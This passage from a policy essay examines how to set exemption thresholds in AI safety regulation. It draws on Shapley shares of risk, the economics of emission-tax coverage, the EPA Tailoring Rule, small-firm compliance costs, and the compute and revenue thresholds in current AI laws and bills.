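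Another way to divide the risk is by Shapley value. An actor's Shapley value is the risk it adds when the actors arrive one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival. In this case the first developer to arrive adds the full point and the rest add nothing. Each developer comes first in one-fiftieth of the orders, so its share is also a fiftieth of a point.

Average and Shapley shares differ when the actors play different roles. Suppose a company publishes a model with safeguards, and two hobbyists each publish a version without them. The extra risk of one percentage point requires the company's model and at least one of the hobbyists. The three can arrive in six orders. In four, at least one hobbyist arrives before the company, so the company's arrival completes the combination. In the other two, the company arrives first and the next hobbyist completes it.

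| | Marginal contribution | Average share | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1 point | 0.33 points | 0.67 points |
| Each hobbyist | 0 | 0.33 points | 0.17 points |

With 50 hobbyists instead of two, the company's Shapley share rises to 98% of the risk, and each hobbyist's falls to about 0.04%. Equal division would assign each of the 51 about 2%, even though the company alone could have prevented all of the risk.

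Parfit gave a good reason not to base decisions on average shares. Four people are needed to work a lift that will save 100 trapped miners, and four are already on their way. A fifth person could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. The fifth person should go elsewhere, because the miners will survive either way. Average shares favor joining, since each of the five rescuers would be credited with 20 lives. Average shares can also be too low. If only four people are available and one of them could save 50 lives elsewhere, an average share of 25 favors leaving, even though 100 people would then die so that 50 could be saved. Kagan also rejects average shares, arguing that a person's share of a group's results doesn't show what difference that person made.

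Judging people only by their marginal contributions can also be misleading. In another of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. It would be absurd to conclude that neither shooter did wrong because neither made a difference. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. To exclude bystanders, he counts only the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

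A regulator therefore needs to work out the combined marginal contribution of everyone the rule would cover. This is the full percentage point for all 50 developers but zero for any 49 of them, because the remaining model is enough for an attacker. Where actors are redundant in this way, a rule that misses a single developer, perhaps because it is abroad, may achieve nothing.

### What is already available

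Defenders of open publication often argue that regulators should judge a new model by its marginal contribution, meaning the risk it adds beyond that from resources people can already get, including other models, search engines and textbooks. If a would-be poisoner can already download an equally capable model, blocking another one deprives its users of something useful without protecting anyone.

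The reasoning is correct when other people's conduct is fixed. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), another philosophy blog post, considers someone who knows that everybody else will bring about a collective harm regardless. Holding back would be pointless for that person, and the blame belongs to the others. But the post sees a real problem for a moral theory in the "each/we dilemma", where everyone follows the theory correctly and together they still produce a bad result. Fifty developers who are all deciding whether to publish are in that position, because each can excuse itself by pointing to the other 49 models even though none of them is available yet.

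When releases come one after another, each one raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a regulator approves any model that adds less than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk, compared with what was available the day before. A thousand releases that each add 1 in 200,000 would all pass, yet together they would add half a percentage point to the yearly risk. The regulator could avoid this by measuring every model against what was available on a fixed date, but it would then eventually reject models that add almost nothing to what everyone already has.

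The comparison is also fair only if the existing model is a real substitute for the new one. A company that offers a powerful model through its own website can watch for misuse and close accounts, so publishing the weights of an equally capable model may add a lot of risk. A new model might also run on cheaper hardware than the old one, which would let more attackers use it.

Some philosophers think that joining in can be wrong even when it makes no difference. Vance adapts a case from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in which four people are pushing a car off a cliff with someone trapped inside, though only three are needed. In Vance's version, the four only want some light exercise, and a passing jogger who knows what will happen joins in for the same reason. Vance concludes that it is generally wrong to take part in a collective activity when the harm is severe and foreseen and staying out requires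 little sacrifice. Sinnott-Armstrong objects that, in an airport so loud that people miss announcements, one more person who talks does nothing wrong. Vance agrees if the noise only makes people miss ordinary flights, but not if the speaker knows that it will stop a donated kidney from reaching a dying patient.

If Vance is right, a developer may have a duty not to publish the fifty-first copy of a dangerous model, but it doesn't follow that a regulator would make anyone safer by stopping it. An inspector who spends a month on that copy is like the fifth rescuer at the mine, and could probably do more good by finding the one lab that is about to publish something new.

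## Where should an exemption line be drawn, and what do exemptions do?

Under the economic theory of exemptions, a government should regulate an actor if the harm avoided, minus what the actor spends on avoiding it, exceeds the cost of monitoring. Otherwise it should exempt the actor. The cost of monitoring includes both inspectors' time and the hours a lab spends preparing for inspections.

De Cara, Henry and Jayet (2018), in *Optimal coverage of an emission tax*, work this out for a tax on pollution. Suppose each tonne does *δ* of damage, and a tax of *δ* per tonne leads a firm to cut its emissions by *a* tonnes at a cost of *c*. Monitoring the firm, including its own paperwork, costs *m*. Taxing it is worthwhile if

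*δa* − *c* > *m*

The left side is the net benefit of the firm's cuts. The tax payment cancels out because it only moves money from the firm to the government.

Officials rarely know the net benefit of taxing each firm or the cost of monitoring it, so they draw the line on something they can see, such as size. If the net benefit grows faster with size than the monitoring cost does, the best line is at the size where the two are equal. If the monitoring cost grows faster, the same reasoning favours taxing small firms and exempting large ones.

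De Cara and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb that needs only totals. Assume that monitoring costs *m* at every firm and that the net benefit is proportional to emissions, at *k* per tonne. A firm that emits *e* tonnes is then worth taxing if *ke* > *m*, so the line is at *m*/*k*. Nobody may know *k*, but if there are *F* firms with average emissions *ē*, monitoring them all costs *M* = *Fm* and produces a net benefit of *N* = *Fkē*. Dividing one by the other gives *M*/*N* = *m*/(*kē*), and therefore

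line = *m*/*k* = (*M*/*N*) × *ē*

If monitoring every firm would cost twice as much as the benefits are worth, the exemption line should be at twice the average firm's emissions. A government needs to know the total cost and the total benefit anyway to decide whether to regulate the industry at all.

### European farms

De Cara and colleagues tried this on a model of 3.7 million farms in the European Union, built from 2009 accounts. The farms emit methane and nitrous oxide, mostly from animals, manure and fertiliser. The average farm emits the equivalent of about 110 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but a quarter of the farms produce about 80% of the total. In the main scenario, each tonne does €30 of damage. Monitoring costs €275 for the average farm, and larger farms cost more to monitor but less per tonne.

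Taxing every farm would produce a net benefit of €544 million a year before monitoring costs of €1,017 million, for a loss of €474 million after rounding. A government choosing only between this tax and no tax would therefore choose no tax. But if farms that emit less than about 370 tonnes are exempt, the tax gains €124 million a year. This exempts 91.5% of farms, which produce 50.7% of emissions. Exempting fewer than about 73% of farms would be worse than having no tax.

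The rule of thumb puts the line at 1.87 × 109.8, or about 205 tonnes. This is too low because the rule leaves out the higher cost of monitoring large farms, and using it loses €37 million of the possible gain. A longer formula that accounts for how costs and benefits change with size loses only €7 million.

The best line depends heavily on how much damage a tonne does:

| Damage per tonne | Best line (tonnes a year) | Farms exempt | Emissions exempt | Yearly gain |
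|---|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | No farm taxed | 100% | 100% | €0 |
| €30 | 370 | 91.5% | 50.7% | €124 million |
| €50 | 138 | 78.5% | 23.6% | €671 million |
| €100 | 19 | 41.5% | 4.0% | €3,662 million |

The best exemption line also depends on the cost of monitoring, which is hard to estimate even for farms. De Cara and colleagues took their lowest figure, €127 a farm, from a French project with 316 farms, and their highest, €1,522, from the running costs of French agri-environmental programmes. At €30 a tonne, the best line exempts 78.5% of farms with the lowest figure and 99.99% with the highest. If monitoring costs rose fully in proportion to emissions, the best policy would be no tax, and a government that followed the rule of thumb would lose €279 million a year.

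A more basic weakness is that size is a mediocre guide to which farms are worth regulating, because some small farms can cut emissions cheaply and some large ones can't. If officials knew every farm's costs and could choose freely, they would still exempt 91.5% of farms, but a different set, and the gain would be €260 million instead of €124 million. Drawing the line by land area or livestock numbers, which farmers already report, would reduce the €124 million gain by €58 million and €37 million respectively.

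### Back to the 2,000 actors

The same rule can be applied to the 2,000 imaginary actors who each had a 1 in 200,000 yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Call the chance *p* and the loss *L*, and suppose that oversight costs *m* a year and removes a fraction *r* of the actor's risk. Oversight is worthwhile if *rpL* > *m*, so the line is at

*p* = *m*/(*rL*)

If $50,000 of oversight a year halves an actor's risk of causing $1 trillion of harm, the oversight breaks even when that risk is 50,000 ÷ (0.5 × 1 trillion), or 1 in 10 million. Exemption is worthwhile only for actors below that level. Each of the 2,000 actors has a risk 50 times higher, and overseeing them all would cost $100 million a year and avoid about $5 billion of expected harm. The legislature's exemption threshold of 1 in 100,000 was therefore 100 times too high.

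The answer changes with the assumed loss:

| Loss from a catastrophe | Exempt actors below | The 2,000 actors |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 100,000 | Exempt |
| $100 billion | 1 in 1 million | Regulate |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 10 million | Regulate |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 100 million | Regulate |

The better choice switches at a loss of $20 billion, which is small for a catastrophe, so an official could misjudge the loss for these actors by a factor of ten or more and still choose correctly. But the choice depends on the product of *p* and *L*, so an error in *p* matters just as much, and *p* is harder to estimate. An official can estimate a farm's emissions fairly well from its herd and fields, but has no comparably good way to estimate *p*. If the true chance were a hundred times lower, at 1 in 20 million, exemption would be the better choice even in the $1 trillion row.

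The fraction *r* may be the hardest to estimate. If $50,000 of oversight removed only 1% of an actor's risk, the rule would just break even. *r* should measure the effect on the world's risk, so it is about zero for a developer whose model duplicates 49 others.

### Six million permits

In 2010, the United States tried to raise an exemption line sharply. The Clean Air Act requires permits from large stationary sources of pollution, such as power plants and factories, and sets the threshold at 100 or 250 tons a year. About 15,000 sources had operating permits under the Act. Those thresholds are far too low for carbon dioxide, because even a modest building can emit hundreds of tons of it a year.

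The problem arose from vehicle regulation. According to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), EPA concluded in 2009 that greenhouse gases from vehicles contribute to a danger to public health and welfare. The agency then set vehicle standards, which, on its reading of the Act, also made greenhouse gases subject to the permit programmes from January 2, 2011.

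EPA (2010) expected "permit gridlock", with state and local authorities able to issue only a tiny fraction of the permits that sources requested. Its answer was the Tailoring Rule, which raised the line for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons a year, or 75,000 tons for the increase from an expansion. EPA estimated the effects as follows:

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sources that need operating permits | 6 million | 15,550 |
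| Share of stationary-source emissions covered | 78% | 67% |
| Yearly cost of operating permits to authorities | $21 billion | $69 million |
| Construction permits a year that address greenhouse gases | 82,000 | 1,600 |
| Yearly cost of construction permits to authorities | $1.5 billion | $36 million |

The rule exempted 99.7% of the sources and gave up 11 percentage points of coverage. Operating permits for the first 67 points cost authorities about $1 million per point, while the last 11 would have cost about $1.9 billion per point. The first 67 cost less partly because 15,000 of the 15,550 sources still covered needed permits for other pollutants anyway.

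The table leaves out what the emission sources would have spent, which makes the case for the exemption look weaker than it was. It also shows only coverage, and a covered plant might cut its emissions a lot or hardly at all. The figures suggest that a 100-ton line was unworkable, but they aren't enough to determine whether the best line was 100,000 tons or, say, 50,000.

EPA meant to lower the line in stages if it could find simpler ways to issue permits. It promised to consider covering smaller sources by July 2012, but ruled out requiring permits for sources under 50,000 tons until at least April 30, 2016. In June 2012 it left the line unchanged, according to EPA's *Clean Air Act Permitting for Greenhouse Gases*.

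The legal difficulty was that Congress had written the thresholds of 100 and 250 into the statute. EPA argued that Congress could not have intended "absurd results", or a programme that nobody could administer. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* in June 2014. Legal Planet's *U.S. Supreme Court Renders Split Decision in Major Climate Change Case* (2014) reported that the justices held, by five votes to four, that a source's greenhouse gases alone could not oblige it to get a permit. The conservative justices thought that rewriting explicit numbers in a statute went too far, according to Brookings' *The Supreme Court Rules on EPA Regulations*.

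But seven justices agreed that EPA could require greenhouse gas controls at sources that needed permits anyway. Justice Scalia's opinion, as quoted in the ABA Journal, contrasted reaching millions of previously unregulated entities with "moderately increasing the demands" on those already regulated. Leiter (2015), in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*, quotes his remark from the bench that EPA was "getting almost everything it wanted". This was about right for operating permits, since EPA had expected only 550 sources to need one for greenhouse gases alone. It was less true of construction permits, since EPA had expected 1,600 of these a year to address greenhouse gases, including 900 that would be needed only because of those gases.

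An appeals court struck down the affected parts of the rule in April 2015. EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration and Title V Permitting Regulations for Greenhouse Gases* describes the changes the agency proposed in August 2016 to make its regulations consistent with the ruling, but the latest document it lists is an extension of the comment period that November.

The rest of the system may now disappear. EPA's repeal of its 2009 finding on vehicles was due to take effect on April 20, 2026, according to National Law Review's *EPA Pulls Trigger on Greenhouse Gas Regulatory Rollbacks* (2026). Beveridge & Diamond note that the repeal leaves EPA's separate findings on stationary sources in place. But Trinity Consultants' *EPA Recission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding Is Final* warns that if the repeal survives, greenhouse gases may no longer count as a regulated pollutant for construction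 permits.

Lawmakers could create the same problem by writing a numerical threshold into an AI statute. A threshold that is sensible one year may cover far too many or far too few actors a few years later, and a regulator may be unable to change it unless the statute expressly allows that.

### Costs that don't shrink with the firm

Small sources would have paid a lot for little benefit under the 100-ton line. Regulation often has this effect because much of the cost of compliance is fixed, as the law professor Steven Bradford explains in *Does Size Matter?* (2004). A firm has to find out what a rule requires, design the forms and train its staff whether it employs five people or five hundred. A company selling securities prepares essentially the same disclosure document for a $1 million offering as for a $100 million one. Bradford cites an estimate that firms with fewer than 20 employees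 spent $6,975 per employee on federal regulations in 2000, 60% more than larger firms did.

The benefits of regulation, on the other hand, usually do shrink with the firm. A minimum wage law protects only five people at a five-person company. If a rule has a fixed cost of *FC*, a further cost of *α* per unit of size and a benefit of *β* per unit, it does more harm than good at any firm smaller than

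*FC*/(*β* − *α*)

For example, a rule that costs $30,000 to set up and $100 per customer, and produces $400 of benefit per customer, should exempt firms with fewer than 100 customers.

The data behind such estimates are not very good. Firms that report their own compliance costs have a reason to exaggerate them. Many studies also compare large firms with small ones that are already partly exempt, which hides some of the difference. Bradford still thinks most of the evidence supports the same conclusion.

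Another law professor, Richard Pierce, objects that small businesses cause a disproportionate share of the harm that regulation is meant to prevent. Bradford answers that some exemption still makes sense, because a small enough firm can't do enough harm to justify the fixed cost of regulation. That is convincing for wages and factory smoke, where the harm shrinks toward zero as firms get smaller. It is much less convincing for AI, because the ten-person firm with a protein-design model could be very dangerous, and cutting its staff to five would not make it less so.

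Bradford advises measuring size by whichever dimension a rule's benefits vary with, which for a lab might be what its models can do. The obvious measure can mislead even in ordinary workplaces. The Los Angeles Times article *Tailored regulation may not spell relief* reports that RAND researchers found fewer deaths at small companies' sites than at same-sized sites belonging to medium-sized companies, although federal safety regulators had put both in the same tier.

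Exemptions have their own costs, because officials have to write and enforce them and every firm has to work out whether it is exempt. When little is at stake, these costs can exceed what an exemption saves, in which case it is better to regulate everyone.

Bradford also argues that a rule can be justified even if it puts small firms out of business. In his example, five firms would each spend 100 to comply with a rule that produces a benefit of 90 at each, so exempting them seems right if they stay separate. If they merged, at a cost of 50, the combined firm could comply for 350 and the benefit would be 450, so regulating them would produce a net gain of 50. Firms can sometimes get part of this saving without merging, by hiring a specialist who spreads the fixed cost over many clients. Providers of standardised pension plans did this for small American employers, and a shared testing service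 might do it for small labs.

A government can also apply lighter duties to smaller firms instead of exempting them from everything. Each tier then has its own exemption line, so the 10,000 imaginary labs described earlier should be exempt from a $50,000 rule but may still fall under a $2,000 one. Bradford points out that, below some firm size, even the lightest tier costs more than it is worth.

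### When firms can choose their side of the line

The discussion so far has treated an actor's size as fixed. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, lets firms choose how much to produce and finds, surprisingly, that higher compliance costs need not justify a higher exemption threshold.

In his model, a firm that produces more than the exempt amount has to comply, which costs it money but makes each unit less harmful. The most efficient firms produce well above that amount and comply. A middle group produces exactly the exempt amount to avoid the rule, and the least efficient firms would have produced less anyway.

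Some firms that comply with a regulation would do almost equally well by shrinking to the exempt amount. If the government raises the exemption line slightly, such a firm shrinks. The compliance costs it saves roughly equal the profit it loses on the units it gives up, so the main effect on society is the change in harm to outsiders. If the firm made 100 units under regulation, each doing $1 of harm, and unregulated units do $2 of harm each, shrinking to 70 units raises the harm from $100 to $140, while shrinking to 40 lowers it to $80. In the second case society is better off when the firm shrinks to avoid the rule, which is why Kaplow finds that firms' incentive to shrink can be too weak as well as too strong.

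Raising the line also lets the middle group expand, which adds output of the more harmful kind. Compliance costs affect the best line only indirectly, by changing which firms are close to indifferent. Kaplow shows that the best exemption can be zero however high those costs are.

This seems to contradict De Cara and colleagues, who see expensive monitoring as the only reason to exempt anyone. But their farms can't cross the exemption line, because it is based on past emissions. An exempted farm carries on as before, and exempting it saves the full cost of monitoring. Whether high compliance costs are a good reason to exempt small AI developers therefore depends a good deal on how easily a larger one could get below the line.

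Firms respond to exemption thresholds. In France, many labour regulations apply only from 50 employees, and Kaplow cites two studies of the resulting distortions, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) and Gourio and Roys (2014). *Tax policy and the missing middle* (Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson, 2011) describes similar evidence from Japan and Italy. When Japan introduced a value-added tax in 1989, with preferential treatment for firms with sales below 500 million yen, firms clustered just under that figure. In Italy, where it is harder to dismiss workers at firms with more than 15 employees, firms near the threshold grow more slowly and tend to stay there.

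Some American companies have stayed small to avoid stricter securities reporting, as Gao, Wu and Zimmerman showed in a 2009 study that Kaplow cites. A later study by Holder, Karim and Robin indicated that the exempt companies produced lower-quality reports than companies only moderately larger. The exemption therefore led some companies to give up growth and left investors with worse information.

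Activity can also move to exempt firms even if no firm shrinks. Becker and Henderson (2000) studied American air quality rules, under which officials rarely inspected small plants. Production shifted towards new small plants, and Kaplow reads their evidence as suggesting that this shift made the air worse. Bradford quotes their finding that regulation encouraged the growth of "small, relatively dirty (unregulated) plants".

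These two responses would have very different effects on AI risk. When a lab trains a weaker model to stay exempt, the world may be safer for it, as in Kaplow's 40-unit case. But a company that moves its riskiest project into an exempt subsidiary can continue the project almost unchanged, with less oversight than before.

Some distortion may be worth accepting. Dharmapala and colleagues show that a government can do best by exempting many small firms from a tax, even though some medium-sized firms shrink to qualify, leaving a "missing middle" of sizes that no firm chooses. Collecting from small firms is expensive and brings in little. In Argentina, 0.1% of business taxpayers remit 49% of the revenue. But their model doesn't allow a firm to split itself into several exempt ones, the response an AI regulator might worry about most.

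A government can make an exemption line harder to exploit. Dharmapala and colleagues suggest lower taxes for firms that would otherwise shrink to avoid them, so that crossing the line costs less. De Cara and colleagues propose taxing only the emissions above the line, though a farm that crossed it would still bear the reporting costs. Their main safeguard is to use historical data, which a farm can't change after the fact. That works for farms because last year's herd is a good guide to this year's. But a new AI lab has no history, and an established one may be about to train a model far more capable than any in its records.

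## Whom do today's AI laws exempt?

Most lawmakers base their exemptions on how many computing operations it takes to train a model. A developer knows roughly what this number will be before training starts, so even a new lab can tell whether a law will apply to it. Several laws and proposals also set a threshold based on what the company earns or spends, which reserves the heaviest duties for the largest firms.

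| Law or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | Company size | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Basic duties above about 10^23, stricter ones above 10^25 | No minimum | In force; duties on these models began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Stricter duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Main duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
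| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Above 10^26 | Stricter duties at two sizes, set by revenue and spending | Bill before a House committee |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Above 10^25 | In the framework behind it, over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research | Draft under revision |

The EU's AI Act covers smaller models than other AI laws do. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A developer can contest the presumption,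 and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

California's compute threshold is ten times higher. SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to JD Supra. All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including affiliates, must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that set its company threshold at $100 million in computing costs, but the amended law follows California. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats the California and New York laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, as a single emerging framework.

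The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would replace these state rules with federal ones. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction on July 23 and its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill has three tiers, all for developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, and each tier keeps the duties of the one below it:

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Duties added |
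|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register and pay a fee |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Submit to ongoing assessment by a licensed outside body |

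In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Congressman Scott Franklin said that the bill covers only a "handful of companies" and ties coverage to substantial research spending. The spending claim is true of the upper two tiers, but the lowest tier has no spending test. To move up, a company must pass one test for what it spends and another for what it earns. A company that spent $9 billion in three years while earning $40 million would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to undergo an audit or publish a framework, even if it were building one of the world's most capable models.

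Combining the figures of affiliated companies should stop a developer from escaping a tier by splitting itself into subsidiaries, which is a risk with any size threshold. But the bill defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled by another, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, which is presumably a drafting error.

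Politico published Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, calling the bill a translation of Anthropic's earlier policy framework into legislative language. That framework, summarised in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, applies only to models above 10^25 FLOP whose developers either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. After safety advocates attacked the draft for making dangerous models harder to block, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

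### What the lab, the hobbyist and the landlord owe

Arcee, the thirty-person lab, trained Trinity Large with about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a 75th of the American 10^26 threshold and an eighth of the 10^25 threshold. Trinity therefore falls outside both state laws and both federal proposals. In the EU it counts as a general-purpose model, and Arcee would have to meet the basic duties if it offered Trinity there. Releasing the model under a free and open licence would exempt Arcee from most of the documentation duties, but it would still need a copyright policy and a summary of training data, neither of which has much to do with catastrophes.

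A hobbyist who fine-tunes Inkling over a weekend almost certainly has no obligations as a developer under any of the five texts. The American texts leave a little doubt because of how they count compute. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes it, and a hobbyist then fine-tunes a copy. On one reading, the company's compute counts toward the copy's total, so the hobbyist has trained a frontier model and must publish a report before sharing it. On the other, a frontier developer is someone who used that much compute themselves. The second reading fits the definition of a frontier developer better, and it is the only one consistent with a law meant for a handful of companies. Adding a sentence to the bill could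 settle which reading applies.

Lintasarta, an Indonesian company that rents out chips, has no duties in that role under today's AI laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were, but the governor vetoed it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists duties only for developers and the bodies that assess them.

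The ten-person firm with a protein-design model is also exempt, and its exemption would be harder to remove than the others'. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply only to a "foundation model", which the FRONTIER Act defines as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A model that only designs proteins does not meet that definition, however much compute was used to train it. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar effect. All of these laws therefore exclude the small contributor with perhaps the largest share of the risk because its model is specialised, and changing the compute threshold would not bring it in.

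Developers exempt from federal rules could also end up exempt from state ones. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new transparency, auditing or incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk from frontier AI, according to Rep. Trahan's office. States could still apply general laws and regulate how people use AI. But they might lose the power to require safety reports from labs just under 10^26 FLOP, depending on how courts read "frontier AI".

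### When a fine-tuner becomes a developer

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training did. Their duties as a provider then cover only the modification. If they can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. One proposal would lower the fraction to 15%.

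A third of Trinity Large's original training compute is about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and 15% is about 2 × 10^23. Those amounts would cost roughly $7 million and $3 million at the price Arcee paid. The hobbyist's few thousand pages of crime fiction come to perhaps two million tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier, one pass through them would take 6 × 13 billion × 2 million, or about 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP, which is around one eight-millionth of the original training compute.

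The choice between a third and 15% therefore affects only a few well-funded companies that retrain other people's models on a large scale. They may be worth covering, since heavy retraining can add abilities the original model lacked. But either fraction misses nearly everyone who removes safeguards, because doing so takes very little compute. A fraction low enough to include hobbyists would also include every hospital that adapts a model to its own notes.

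Both versions also have the same flaw as the one percent argument. If ten developers fine-tune a model in turn, each adding 10% of the original compute, together they double the total, but none of them crosses either threshold. A rule could count all compute added to a model since its first release, but the tenth developer would need records from the other nine.

### What each measure misses

Training compute is at least somewhat related to what a model can do, but it doesn't capture gains from other sources, such as better algorithms, better data, or using a more capable model as a teacher. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, which performed close to the best American models of the time. It reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which by the same rule of thumb is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below every threshold in the table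 except Europe's lowest.

Training cost is hard to use as a threshold because it is unclear whose costs to count. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, give the example of a developer that spends $10 million fine-tuning a model on which another company spent $40 million. The cost of the resulting model could reasonably be counted as $10 million or $50 million. They also estimate the cost of a real model, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on a million worked answers from a stronger system. The final run probably cost less than $1,000. The research behind the answers very likely cost millions, and including all of Meta's and DeepSeek's related research would bring the total closer to $1 billion. A threshold anywhere between those extremes could cover or exempt the same model, depending on which costs are counted.

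Appenzeller and Perault, who write for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, prefer to base exemptions on revenue. They argue that a company with high revenue has shown that people use its products and can afford lawyers and auditors. Revenue is also easy to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities. This is a good argument, but it is mostly about who can afford to comply with a rule. A company or a hobbyist can release a dangerous model for free and earn no revenue from it. Appenzeller and Perault also mention a Texas proposal with a $100 billion revenue threshold, which they say would still separate startups from very large companies, though it would also exempt a company that earned $99 billion.

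In its 2025 report, the expert group that advised California's governor on AI policy opposed thresholds based on a developer's size, because a small company can build a very capable model. It gave DeepSeek as the example. The legislature partly ignored this advice in SB 53, which uses compute to decide which developers it covers and revenue to decide which of them must do more. Combining the two measures is better than using either alone if danger and ability to pay both matter, but the revenue test still exempts a low-revenue developer of a leading model from having to publish a safety framework.

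Laws could instead regulate companies as a whole. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that whether a frontier AI law applies should depend mainly on the organisation, for instance on its yearly spending on AI research or computing, and that the law should focus on the organisation's procedures and activities. Appenzeller and Perault unintentionally support this approach by estimating that as much as 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final training run, in experiments, data and failed attempts. A threshold based on yearly spending would include that work, which a threshold based on the final run misses. Regulating the whole company also suits risks that aren't tied to a particular model, such as poor security at a company whose staff use unreleased systems every day.

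However, regulating by company makes little sense for small contributors. A person working alone has no board that could form a risk committee, and a spending threshold high enough to single out leading companies exempts all the small ones. The Carnegie Endowment proposal is meant for frontier AI, and it leaves some room for rules based on models and uses.

Testing what a model can do comes closest to measuring its danger. A law based on such tests would cover the protein-design firm and exempt a large but harmless translation model. But someone has to run the tests before anyone knows whether the law applies, so even exempt developers pay part of the cost of regulation. Developers that hope for an exemption also have a reason not to test thoroughly. The EU avoids testing every model by using a compute threshold as the default and letting the Commission designate models below it, but the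 Commission has to notice in time which models to designate.

Capability tests also need a baseline, and the FRONTIER Act partly provides one. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore excuse its model by pointing to a textbook but not to 49 similar models, which would stop each release from raising the baseline for the next. Another clause makes this less clear because it covers help with weapons only if the help is "not publicly available", and a lawyer could argue that a free model's help is publicly available.

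### Do rules for small firms protect large ones?

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a safety law that covers small developers may leave the large ones with fewer rivals. Customers would then pay more, and a few firms would gain more control over an important technology. That concentration of control might itself be dangerous.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, has made this argument against Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that he accuses its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "regulatory capture", by which he means using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. When the draft bill leaked, Sacks wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches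 Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30, he put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

Bradford's evidence from other industries suggests this is partly right, and penalties can also weigh most on small firms. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, whatever the size of the developer. A single violation fined at the maximum rate for fifty days would use up all the money Arcee had raised. Penalties under Anthropic's framework would be easier on small firms because they depend on a company's global revenue.

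Duties on large developers can also hurt exempt small developers that build on published models. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing the weights of a frontier model counts as a substantial modification, so the developer has to publish a new report. One report is unlikely to deter a company the size of Amazon from releasing weights, but heavier duties might, and everyone who fine-tunes published models would then have fewer to work with.

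Sacks's argument seems overstated as an objection to the 10^25 line itself, though. Anthropic's framework has a company test as well as a compute test, so a startup that trained a model with 10^25 FLOP would still be exempt unless it earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on research. If the draft keeps that test, it can't cover most Silicon Valley companies at anything like their present size. A run of 10^25 FLOP would also have cost about $150 million at Arcee's rate, three times what the company had raised. If the price of computing halved every two years, the cost of such a run would take nearly six years to fall to that of Trinity.

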